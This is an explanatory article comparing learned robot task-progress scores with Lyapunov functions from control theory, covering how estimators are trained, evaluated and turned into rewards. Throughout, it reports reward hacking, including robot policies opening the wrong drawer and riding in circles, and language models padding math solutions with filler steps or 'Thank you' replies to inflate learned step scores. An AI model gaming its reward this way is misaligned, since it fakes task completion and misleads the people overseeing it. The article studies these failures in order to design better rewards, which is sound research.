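# Should learned task-progress estimators behave like certified Lyapunov functions?

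## Progress scores, Lyapunov functions and why one might resemble the other

A task-progress estimator is a learned model that takes observations (usually camera images) and a description of a task, and returns a progress score, p, for how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 (not begun) to 1 (done). Robotics researchers use progress scores to monitor robots, to sort training data and, increasingly, as the reward from which a robot learns. A Lyapunov function, a much older tool from control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems), also assigns one number to each state of a system. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system takes. For some systems, engineers can prove that a function has these properties at every state in a region. Researchers assess whether a progress score can be trusted by testing it on recorded executions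 and by measuring how well robots do after training with it.

Suppose a robot arm in front of a stack of drawers is told to open the middle one. At the start, the progress score p is near 0. It might be 0.3 when the gripper closes on the handle, 0.7 when the drawer is half out, and 1 when it is fully open. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real robot on almost the same task, but with a different kind of reward. An extra camera watches the second drawer, which is marked with red tape, and the robot gets a reward only once that drawer is fully open. It gets nothing for opening it halfway or for opening the wrong drawer. Such a reward is hard to cheat but gives very little information. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a success signal at the end doesn't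 distinguish an action that moved the task forward from one that did nothing or undid earlier work. A progress score can distinguish them, at least when it is right.

The worry is that training on the score will produce a policy that raises its reward without opening the right drawer. Something close to this has already happened. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm on the middle-drawer task against Robometer, a reward model that scores robot video against an instruction. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed the task but pulled the upper drawer further open. Training raised the first figure by 10.2 percentage points and the second by 10.9. That reward was Robometer's estimate of the chance of success, read off the last frame. Robometer's own training recipe, which pays for predicted progress at each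 step, did no better: success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. When the same researchers trained on the simulator's true record of the drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly moved. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures went from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after Robometer training, against 10.0% after training on the true record. (The margin of error on that last gap is wide, about 10 points either way.)

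### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it needs only a few terms. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: for the drawer task, the arm's joint angles, the positions of the drawers, and how fast everything is moving. An action is a command to the motors. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives odds over actions. After each step the robot receives a reward, which is just a number. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the largest expected value of

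r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

That objective contains no description of the drawer task, so training produces the behavior the designer intended only as far as the reward captures it. When a policy earns high reward without accomplishing the intended task, this is called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recalls two early cases. In a boat-racing game, the boat drove in circles collecting powerups and never finished the race. In another experiment, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it was holding the ball. A progress score could likewise reward a policy for repeating the same partial progress or for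 reaching a state that only looks like success, and fixing one of these weaknesses may not fix the other.

### Energy, and functions like it

The standard first example of a Lyapunov function is a pendulum with friction at its pivot. Push it and it swings, loses height and comes to rest. Proving this by writing down where the pendulum is at each moment is hopeless in practice, since the equation of motion has no convenient solution. The proof goes through energy. LAAS's *Stability Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, writes the energy so that it is zero when the pendulum hangs still:

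E = mgl(1 − cos θ) + ½ml²ω²

Here m is the mass, l the length, g the strength of gravity, θ the angle from straight down and ω the angular speed. The rate of change of E is ω times (mgl sin θ + ml² × the angular acceleration). By the equation of motion, the expression in parentheses equals −bω, where b is the strength of the friction. So the energy E changes at the rate −bω², which means it falls whenever the pendulum is moving and never rises.

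Two details of this example matter later. First, the energy stops falling at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, notes that this lasts only an instant before gravity moves the pendulum again, and that LaSalle's theorem can then be used to prove that the pendulum settles even though its energy is not always falling. Second, a pendulum balanced exactly upright does not move, so its energy stays at 2mgl and it never reaches the bottom. The claim that the pendulum comes to rest hanging down is therefore true only over a region that excludes this state.

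A Lyapunov function generalises energy to systems that have no useful physical energy to speak of. For a robot that acts in steps, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start from a rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action. Fix one policy π and let it choose all the actions. The next state is then f(s, π(s)), with no choices left open, and the resulting system is the closed loop. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for that closed loop if

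- V is 0 at the goal,
- V is above 0 at every other state, and
- V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s) at every state s other than the goal.

If such a V exists, the closed loop is asymptotically stable, which means that paths starting close to the goal state stay close to it and converge to it. This definition assumes a single goal state, but an open drawer corresponds to many states, since the arm may be anywhere once the drawer is out. The version in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) fits this case better because V is zero on a whole set of goal states, and positive and decreasing outside it.

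A function that meets these conditions at every state tested is still only a candidate. Tedrake gives a one-dimensional example in which x changes at the rate −x + x³. If V = ½x², then V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴. V falls at every nonzero point one could sample between −0.9 and 0.9, even if one samples a thousand of them. At x = 1.1, though, V rises at a rate of about 0.25, and the state moves away from zero. Algebra covers all the points at once, showing that −x² + x⁴ is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1 and positive beyond. The function together with that proof and the region it covers is a certificate. The state x = 1.1 is a counterexample to any claim about a larger region that includes it. Tedrake grants that dense sampling does work if one may also assume the functions are smooth enough between the samples, but that assumption is then part of the proof. When V is a neural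 network, nobody can do the algebra by hand, so engineers use programs called verifiers. In every case the proof is about the equations, so it covers the real robot only as far as f describes it.

### Turning the score upside down

Let V = 1 − p. A finished task has p = 1, so V = 0. An unfinished task has p below 1, so V is positive. V falls exactly when p rises. Suppose an estimator gave a score of 1 exactly when the drawer was open, and its score rose at every step of some robot's behaviour until then. If p were also continuous and depended only on the state, 1 − p would be a Lyapunov function for that robot's closed loop. For p to depend only on the state, the state may have to include some record of what the robot has already done. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up several objects in turn, where the first and second picks look nearly the same but represent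 different amounts of progress.

Progress scores and Lyapunov functions are related by more than a change of sign. In optimal control, the cost-to-go is the total cost that will accumulate from a given state under the best possible policy. Tedrake shows that it falls at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost, so if costs are never negative, the cost-to-go can serve as a Lyapunov function. Informally, a progress score is a cost-to-go inverted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, since it measures how much of the job is left. Conversely, Kushwaha and Biron describe researchers who reward a robot for lowering a Lyapunov function V, using −V as the potential in potential-based shaping (a way of adding reward for changes in a number attached to each state). With V = 1 − p, that potential is the progress score minus 1.

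Long and colleagues stress that the value functions learned in reinforcement learning, which estimate discounted future cost or reward, do not naturally meet Lyapunov's decrease requirement, partly because of discounting. They reuse a small example in which the next state is 2x + u, the robot chooses u, and each step costs x² + u². The best policy brings x to zero only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, their formula gives a best policy under which x grows by about 38% per step. This policy never reaches the goal, but it is optimal for its objective because discounting gives little weight to the later steps, when x is very large.

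The difference that matters most for progress scores is that a Lyapunov function is specific to one policy. It belongs to a closed loop that includes the policy π, so changing π changes the next state, and the decrease must be proved again. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the existing way of learning a neural Lyapunov function as fitting it to on-policy data, meaning data from the policy under study. Long and colleagues certify policies that have finished training. They also train controllers and certificates together, but the resulting certificate is still for the controller trained with it.

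A progress score used as a reward has to work for policies that do not exist yet. In the drawer experiment, each training run went through 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and training kept changing the policy to favour whatever scored well. If the score is wrong at a state that the original policy never visits, the error does no harm at first. Once a later policy reaches that state and gets a high reward there, training will steer towards it. A proof that V falls under the original policy does not protect against this.

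The decrease condition can also fail because of the policy rather than the score. Suppose the robot opens the upper drawer and stops short of the goal, with p at 0.9. V then stays at 0.1, so the condition fails. It would fail for any score, because no Lyapunov function exists for a robot that stops short of the goal. The failure shows that the policy is bad, but it is no evidence about the score. One way to avoid this is to use a control Lyapunov function, which requires only that some available action lowers V at each state short of the goal. The condition then doesn't depend on any particular policy, but it also doesn't establish whether the policy in use takes such an action.

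### Three questions about one score

Asking whether a progress score is "good enough" to train on combines three questions, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

The closest counterpart to Lyapunov's decrease condition is that the score should rise during good behaviour. An estimator's scores over a whole episode form what *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) calls a progress curve, which can show a robot advancing, stalling, slipping back and recovering. But good behaviour does not make progress at every step. Zhang and colleagues mention waiting, searching and careful alignment as stretches where a correct score may stay flat for a long time. The pendulum's energy also goes flat, but only for instants. Requiring V to fall at every step might therefore reject a correct score, though some weaker versions of the condition would not.

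A policy may be able to earn reward by going in circles, as the boat did. In the drawer task, it would repeatedly pull the drawer open and push it shut. This earns nothing if the reward is the undiscounted change in p and p gives each state exactly one number, because if opening the drawer earns 0.5, shutting it loses 0.5. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) builds its score this way, as a potential between 0 and 1 whose differences add up over any sequence of steps. A delta model scores the change between two observations directly, so its scores need not cancel over a loop. It might give +0.5 for opening the drawer and −0.4 for shutting it, and then every loop earns 0.1. Whether there are loops with a positive total reward depends on the reward and on which moves the robot can physically make, but not on which policy is being trained, so ruling them out looks like a more natural target for a proof than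 the decrease condition.

A progress score can rise steadily while the robot does the wrong task. A robot told to open the middle drawer may instead open the upper one in a single smooth motion and stop, and its score climbs as it does so. On the untrained policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 over all attempts. The usual accuracy check missed this. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but mostly because little had happened in most of the failures, which made them easy to score low. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one, so its scores reflected whether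 a drawer had been opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

The robot's success rate would not have revealed the problem either, because it went up. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. Lyapunov's conditions bear on this only through the goal set, which somebody has to supply. If an engineer defines the goal by the position of the middle drawer, then a score of 1 for an open upper drawer breaks the condition that V be positive away from the goal, and a verifier could in principle return that state as a counterexample. A score of 0.9 would not break the condition. If the engineer instead defines the goal as whatever the estimator scores as 1, the proof can succeed with the wrong drawer open.

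## How progress estimators are trained and where their scores go wrong

Many of the errors in progress scores come from the labels used in training. Estimators learn mostly from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. These recordings contain images, joint positions, motor commands and usually a note of whether the attempt succeeded. They don't include a progress score for each frame, so researchers have to invent one.

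### Labels from the clock

The easiest way to label training data is by elapsed time. In a successful demonstration with M frames, frame i gets the label i/M, so nobody has to watch the video. A neural network learns to predict that label from the frame (or the last few frames) and the task description, and outputs an absolute score between 0 and 1. This method assumes that a later frame is always closer to completion. *PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent variant that trains the model to match the number of action steps left until the last frame. It includes failed attempts, where the last frame shows wherever the robot happened to stop, though during online training it scores such attempts against an average of successful endings.

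Temporal ranking uses only the order of the frames, training the network to score a later frame above an earlier one by any margin. It makes the same assumption that later frames show more progress. As Zhang and colleagues note, comparisons are easier to collect than accurate numbers, but somebody still has to turn the ranking into a number before a robot can train on it.

Suppose an operator must slide a block 10 cm to a mark on a table and leave it at rest there. The operator moves it 6 cm, hesitates for three frames, pushes it past the mark and pulls it back. True progress here is the fraction of the original 10 cm distance to the mark that has been closed.

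| Frame | Distance to mark | True progress | Time label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 7 cm | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 cm | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 cm | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 cm | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4 cm | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 cm | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 3 cm (past it) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4 cm (past it) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 2 cm (past it) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 cm | 1.0 | 1.0 |

During the hesitation, the block stands still while the time label climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, so frames 2 to 5 are nearly identical pictures with four different labels. The label also climbs from frame 6 to frame 8, although the block ends up farther from the mark. For frames 2 to 5, a network given one frame at a time can at best predict roughly the average label, 0.35. Over many demonstrations, such averages may still roughly track progress. A network given several consecutive frames can do worse by detecting that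 time is passing and raising its score for that reason.

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that when a robot folds T-shirts, the same flattened shirt can have a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The label varies because flattening the shirt takes a few motions or many, depending on how it landed.

### Stages and rewound video

Their remedy is to label stages. Annotators mark where each stage begins and ends (grab the shirt, flatten it, fold it and so on). For each stage k, the researchers compute ᾱₖ, the average share of a demonstration that the stage takes up. A frame inside stage k then gets the label

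y = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτ

where Pₖ₋₁ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages and τ runs from 0 to 1 across the stage. If grabbing takes 10% of the time on average and flattening 40%, a freshly flattened shirt gets 0.5 in every demonstration, however long the flattening took. Inside a stage the label still comes from the clock, so a pause halfway through flattening counts as progress.

Chen and colleagues also left demonstrations with serious mistakes out of training, so the remaining labels never went down. To include some that did, they added rewound stretches of video to the training data, as an earlier method, ReWiND, had done. Testing on demonstrations alone would have hidden the benefit, because the model trained without rewound video was if anything slightly more accurate on held-out demonstrations, with a mean squared error of 0.008 against 0.009. But when they had it sort 36 attempts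 by a real robot into successes, partial successes and failures, it got 30 right, against 35 for the model trained with rewound video. They describe the model trained without it as overly optimistic.

In *WARP-RM*, Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) train a delta model entirely on altered playback. They sample a window of 32 frames from a successful demonstration, speeding the video up, slowing it down and sometimes reversing it. Each frame's label is its signed distance in time from the first frame of the window. From the model's predictions they compute a speed of progress, which is about 1 at the pace of the reference demonstrations, near 0 at a standstill, and negative when the task goes backwards. Because the labels are relative, a long hesitation early in a demonstration doesn't shift all the later labels. Labels still rise during a pause inside the window, though training on only the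 1,950 shortest demonstrations they had probably helps.

Yu and colleagues checked the result against mistakes that independent annotators had marked earlier. In 23 of 24 cases, the predicted speed was lower during the mistake than during a productive stretch of the same length from the same episode. The scores also helped in choosing training data. A robot that imitated every T-shirt demonstration of up to 90 seconds folded the shirt in 2 of 20 trials, while one that imitated only the stretches the model rated as fast succeeded in 19. They concede that reversed video can be physically implausible. When a robot drops a shirt, the shirt falls freely, whereas a lift played backwards shows the gripper lowering it. They advise checking on each new task whether the synthetic setbacks resemble real ones closely enough.

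### Labels from distances and events

In *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure progress by distance rather than time. Their method, PRIME, combines all the demonstrations of a task into one graph, in which every recorded moment is a node. Edges join consecutive moments of the same demonstration, as well as moments from different demonstrations if the gripper is in nearly the same place and the camera images look alike. The length of an edge depends on how far the gripper moves and how much its fingers open or close. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds d, the length of the shortest route from each moment to a successful ending, and an estimator learns to predict d.

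In the block example, the four frames of hesitation would all get about the same d, since almost no distance separates them. If another operator once moved the block straight onto the mark, frame 6 would have a short route through that demonstration, and d would go up during the overshoot. This works only if the robot can actually make the moves that the edges between demonstrations represent. Over 99.4% of such edges replayed on the physical arm were moves it could make.

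One test of fine discrimination used 120 pairs of observations that differ slightly but decisively, such as a peg just above its hole and a peg that has drifted sideways. PRIME ordered 92.5% of the pairs correctly. The plain clock was the best of the seven alternatives at 70.0%, ahead of several much more elaborate models.

Time-based progress scores did badly when robots used them for imitation learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues trained policies on four physical tasks, once with sloppy demonstrations and once with expert ones, using each progress score to decide which steps to imitate more often. In all eight comparisons, time-based scores gave a lower success rate than imitating every step equally. On the harder of two peg-insertion tasks with sloppy demonstrations, equal imitation succeeded in 20% of 30 trials, time-based scores in 10% and PRIME in 70%. Time-based scores were more useful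 in simulated reinforcement learning, where they raised success from 54.0% to 60.8%. PRIME reached 67.4%, but results varied by about 6 points between runs, so its lead over time-based scores is less certain.

Straight-line distance fails when a task has several stages, although it is simpler than a graph. One of the four tasks was to open a drawer and then place an object. The gripper can be equally far from its final position before and after the drawer opens. The success rate fell from 96.7% with the graph to 33.3% with straight-line distance.

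PRIME measures setbacks in gripper travel, and some setbacks have no obvious length. If a cup slips out of the gripper and lands on the table, it is hard to say how much progress remains, but clearly less than before. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, train on judgements of this kind. Their annotators mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries, along with a reference moment for comparison. Clean successes still get time labels, which fix the scale. Frames from marked events get no number of their own, only a comparison. For a setback with a recovery, the penalty on the score p of a frame in between is

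[p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]₊²

where pₐ is the score before the setback, pᵣ the score after the recovery, m a margin, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Suppose pₐ is 0.6, pᵣ is 0.65 and m is 0.1. A frame with the cup on the table then costs nothing if it scores 0.5 or less, and a score of 0.7 costs 0.2² = 0.04.

To find out what the event labels contribute, the researchers trained several reward models from the same starting point and used each to train policies on four simulated tasks. Average success over the course of training was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% with event comparisons added. Adding judgements about which of two whole recordings was better instead gave 19.4%, so information about when things went wrong seems to account for the improvement. Keeping the extra recordings but switching off the penalty gave 19.1%.

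On held-out recordings of setbacks without recovery, a model trained further on event comparisons alone satisfied 59% of the labelled relations, more than any other model. The combined model satisfied 54% and the time-only model 42%. But the comparisons-only model's scores varied by only 0.002 within a recording, far too little to serve as a reward. The combined model missed nearly half of these setbacks but was still a more useful reward than the alternatives. After 30 minutes of training on three physical insertion tasks, robots succeeded 60.0% of the time with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and about 23% with a reward for success only.

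### A fidelity measure that a clock would pass

Researchers usually judge an estimator by its value-order correlation. They rank the frames of a recording by predicted score and compute the correlation between those ranks and the frames' chronological order. A value of 1 means that each frame scored higher than all earlier ones. The correlation ignores the size of the increases, so a score that rises from 0.50 to 0.51 can do as well as one that rises from 0 to 1.

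For the block demonstration, the time label has a value-order correlation of exactly 1. True progress has a correlation of about 0.85, because it stays flat during the hesitation and falls during the overshoot. The measure would therefore give the time label a higher rating than true progress, even though the time label is wrong.

One response is to compute it only on clean successes, as *ProcVLM* (2026) does. That is fair to the estimator, but progress and elapsed time agree on clean successes, so a high value doesn't show which of the two the estimator has learned. For failures, *ProcVLM* uses a separate measure, which takes the first frame where the score peaks as the model's estimate of when things went wrong and compares it with the point a human marked. Other evaluations assume steady progress more directly. *SRPO* (2025), for example, counts the share of steps on which the score rises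 as one of five signs of a good progress reward.

The clearest evidence that value-order correlation misses mistakes comes from Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. They recorded people steering a robot arm through four tasks and marked each moment at which the operator began to correct a mistake. They then measured how often a frame from shortly before the mistake scored higher than a frame from around the marked moment. Random scores would get 0.5 on this test, and scores that always rose with time would get 0. Robometer had the highest value-order correlation of the four models tested, 0.994, but got only 0.086 on this test. Its scores were higher after the correction than at the mistake 83% of the time, but scores that mostly rise with time would also be expected to show this.

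Robometer is a general-purpose model, so it may have been at a disadvantage on these particular tasks. But a model the researchers trained themselves, on the number of steps left until success, wasn't much better. It had a value-order correlation of 0.985 and got 0.296 on the comparison. Their own method leaves out the time labels around each marked moment and instead trains on pairs of frames, requiring the score to fall as the mistake develops and rise once the correction starts. It had a correlation of 0.987 and got 0.740 on the comparison. Robots that imitated demonstrations weighted by this method's scores succeeded in 80% of trials on average, compared with 63% with weights from the steps-to-success model and 41% with no weighting.

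In one of their ablations, instead of training on pairs, they added a dip to the time labels around each mistake and trained the network to predict the altered labels. The value-order correlation rose to 0.994, but the score on the comparison fell from 0.740 to 0.486. Anyone choosing between the two versions by value-order correlation would have chosen the one that missed more mistakes. *ProgressFlip* (2026), which takes its labels from the moments when a human took over from a robot and handed control back, found a similar gap between the two kinds of measure. All the trained models it compared had value-order correlations above 93%, but on real robots its own model scored the period after a recovery above the failure 80.2% of the time, while a rival did so only 60.4% of the time.

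*Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) corrects the existing measure instead of adding others. It correlates predictions with a reference progress curve, once with the video playing forwards and once in reverse, and sets the combined score to zero if the two correlations differ in sign. An estimator that only tracked elapsed time would score zero, because its predictions would rise in both directions.

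### Recordings with real mistakes in them

Better tests need recordings of things going wrong, which are scarce. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released a benchmark of 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours, in which a robot turns over parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Of these, 263 contain a mistake followed by a recovery, and all end in success. Annotators marked the stages and the frames that showed an error, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

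The reference score rises through each stage, much as in SARM. During a marked error it falls at the rate at which it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise go below zero. It then climbs fast enough to reach the stage's final value when the stage ends. The annotators determine the direction of these changes, but their size is a convention. An error in the bottle task lasts 55 frames on average, and an episode has about 580 labelled frames. A typical error therefore lowers the score by roughly a tenth of the full task, whether the robot fumbled a grasp or dropped a bottle it had already scanned.

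On the bottle task, the researchers' own model, REMORA, was off by 0.033 on average, and SARM, trained on the same targets, by 0.035. SARM ordered the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959. REMORA was clearly better at matching frame-to-frame changes in the reference's slope, with about a third of SARM's error. These figures are averages over whole episodes, and marked errors fill only about 3% of the labelled bottle frames. For parcels, only one of the 196 test episodes contains a mistake. The averages therefore mostly measure ordinary progress. The main direct evidence of how the models respond to errors is a single plotted episode, in which REMORA follows the dip in progress more closely.

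*RoboValue* (2026) isolates an estimator's response better. It uses recordings that share the same initial failure, after which the robot continues the error, recovers, or tries to recover and fails. It also tests whether the steepest drop in an estimator's score coincides with the start of the error.

### Three ways for a score to be wrong

The score sometimes drops while the robot is making progress. One cause is that different stages of a task can look alike. If a network gives 0.3 and 0.7 equal probability, the average is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases, and an estimate made separately for each frame can jump as the probabilities shift. REMORA outputs a distribution over possible scores and follows the peak closest to the previous estimate. On the bottle task, this cut the average error from 0.060 to 0.033 compared with taking the median at every frame. False drops penalize good actions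 and make V = 1 − p rise while the robot is doing well, so checking the decrease condition on recorded successes would find them.

The clock-like scores have the opposite defect. They rise even when the robot stalls or undoes its work, so V keeps falling and passes the same check. A score can look more like a Lyapunov function because it doesn't reflect mistakes.

Reporting the highest score so far would remove false dips but make this worse. Even with a perfect estimator, the block's reported score would stay at 0.9 while the block slid to 4 cm past the mark, where true progress is 0.6. A single mistaken spike would last for the rest of the attempt. The score would also no longer be a function of the state, since two attempts with the block in the same place could have different scores. Despite these problems, the value-order correlation would improve from 0.85 to 0.95.

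A third defect is a high score on a state unlike anything in the training data. Recorded demonstrations can't reveal this defect because they don't contain such states. In *ProgAgent*, Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) try to suppress these scores while the policy learns. Their estimator takes the first image, the current image and an image of the goal, and predicts a bell curve over possible progress values. On expert videos it learns time labels in the usual way. On images from the policy's own attempts, a second loss, which they call push-back, pulls the prediction towards a very wide bell curve centred on zero. If the predicted mean is μ and the wide curve has standard deviation σ, the part of the loss that acts on the mean is μ²/(2σ²), which penalises high scores most. Since the reward uses only the mean, push-back lowers the reward in places the expert never went.

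The push-back loss applies to everything the policy does, including what it does well. As the policy improves, its images come to resemble the expert's, and the two losses then push the same predictions in opposite directions, with a hand-tuned weight that determines which has more effect. Tan and colleagues found that removing push-back substantially lowered the success rate on the last of three simulated tasks, which suggests that unfamiliar states were a problem there. Their direct evidence about the scores is thinner. It consists of a plot of one expert attempt, one success and one failure, in which the score stays low on the failure. Push-back also works only on states that the policy has already reached, so the estimator may wrongly reward the policy in those states before it learns to score them low.

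## How a progress score becomes a reward and when going in circles pays

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, while a progress estimator supplies a score for every state, so the score has to be converted into a reward. The choice of conversion determines which errors in the score a policy can exploit. The simplest conversion uses the raw score of the state the robot has just reached. Another rewards only rises in the score and ignores falls. A third uses the difference p(s′) − p(s), where p is the progress score, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. The potential-based form, γp(s′) − p(s), differs only in multiplying the new score by the discount factor γ.

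A small example shows how the conversions differ. A task has two unfinished states, A with p = 0.2 and B with p = 0.6, and γ is 0.9. From A the robot can move to B. From B it can go back to A, stay where it is, or finish the task, which ends the attempt at p = 1. In the drawer task, A might be a hand on the handle and B a drawer pulled a little over halfway. The table shows the reward each conversion gives, not counting any separate reward for success.

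| Conversion | A to B | B to A | One lap, undiscounted | Looping for ever from A, discounted | A to B to finish, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, p(s′) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.11 | 1.5 |
| Positive part, max(0, p(s′) − p(s)) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.11 | 0.76 |
| Plain difference, p(s′) − p(s) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Potential-based, γp(s′) − p(s) | 0.34 | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

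(The bottom right entry counts the finished state as 0 instead of 1, for a reason that comes up below.)

Under the raw score, a robot loses reward by finishing, because the rewards stop when the task ends. Shuttling between A and B forever gives a return of 4.11, while parking at B gives 0.6 at every step, for a return of 6. The positive part gives no reward for parking, but the robot can collect more reward by going back and advancing again. This conversion is therefore the most likely to make the robot go in circles.

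When the reward is the plain difference in progress score, a lap from A to B and back earns a total of zero without discounting. With discounting, the rise from A to B counts for slightly more than the fall back to A because it comes one step earlier. The robot therefore gains 0.04 on the first lap and 0.21 over all laps, which is less than the 0.4 it would get by going to B and stopping there, and much less than the 0.76 for finishing.

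In the potential-based form, the discounted reward for the first lap is 0.34 − 0.9 × 0.42 = −0.038. Each later lap contributes 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total is −0.038/0.19, or exactly −0.2. Going to B and staying there gives 0.34 followed by −0.06 at every step, and the discounted total is again −0.2, as it is for every other endless policy that starts from A.

### Circles outside the example

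*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case of rewarding rises in progress and ignoring falls. A learning program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

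*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with a handful of states. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so a round trip earns 1. The example has no discounting, so after a hundred or so round trips the agent has earned more than it would have by going straight to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move in the wrong direction, a round trip totals −2, the same as it would without the designer's changes.

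Language models have exploited the raw score in much the same way. A process reward model scores each written step of a mathematical solution, usually for correctness. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores to a reward for correct final answers and trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, then continued with single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The return was 146.42, and since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

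The model got worse at mathematics too. Training on correct answers alone raised its accuracy on a standard set of competition problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was down to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. The reward has the same defect as the raw score in the A–B example, because it gives credit for every further step whether or not the step helps. This isn't strictly a loop, though, since a text that keeps growing never returns to an earlier state.

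Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces anything still above zero with zero, so an extra step can lose reward but never gain any. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, so the process rewards for a whole solution add up to the score of its first step, however many steps follow. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on correct answers alone, so the repairs mainly stopped the step scores from doing harm. Delta also leaves a small distortion, because the model writes the first step and can still raise its total reward by opening with something that scores well.

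Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the step scores but changed how training combines them. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum, so padding the solution with easy steps can't raise its score. Steps up to and including the worst one get that lowest score as their return, and later steps get zero. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5 over five benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30 by step 80. With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3.

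The improvement didn't last when the learned scores were the only reward. At around step 270, the scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started giving replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. The reward model scores each step without any information about whether more steps follow, and a polite remark contains no error. When Cheng and colleagues supplied checked answers for about a tenth of the 8,000 training problems, training stayed stable and the average reached 53.3, compared with 48.3 for a model trained with checked answers for all the problems and no learned scores.

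PURE would not transfer well to progress scores. A correct solution has no bad steps, so its minimum is high, but even a successful robot attempt starts with low progress, so its minimum is low. In the A–B example, the minimum is 0.6 whether the robot stops at B or goes on to finish the task.

### Loitering

A robot can also waste its time by standing still. Let finishing from B be risky: an attempt succeeds with probability q, and otherwise the object falls somewhere out of reach, a dead state with a score of 0. Under the plain difference, success earns 0.4 and failure costs 0.6, so trying is worth

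0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6

on average. Staying at B is worth 0. The best policy therefore stays at B for ever whenever q is below 0.6, and training would teach a robot that succeeds half the time to stop trying.

A separate reward of 1 for success lowers the threshold but does not remove it. Trying is then worth 2q − 0.6, so the robot loiters whenever q is below 0.3. In general, with a success reward of R, it loiters whenever q is below p(B)/(1 + R). With a success reward of 1, a robot at a state that scores 0.9 loiters unless its chance of success is at least 45%. The robot therefore becomes more cautious as its progress score rises, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer wants.

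Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, rearrange the sum to show what the plain difference rewards over an endless attempt. The return equals

−p(s₀) + (1 − γ)[p(s₁) + γp(s₂) + γ²p(s₃) + …]

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states. The starting score p(s₀) is the same for every policy, and the bracket is the discounted total of the raw scores. So among endless attempts, the plain difference and the raw score have exactly the same favourites. Tan and colleagues call this the semantic trap and argue that it encourages a robot to reach a high-scoring state and stagnate there.

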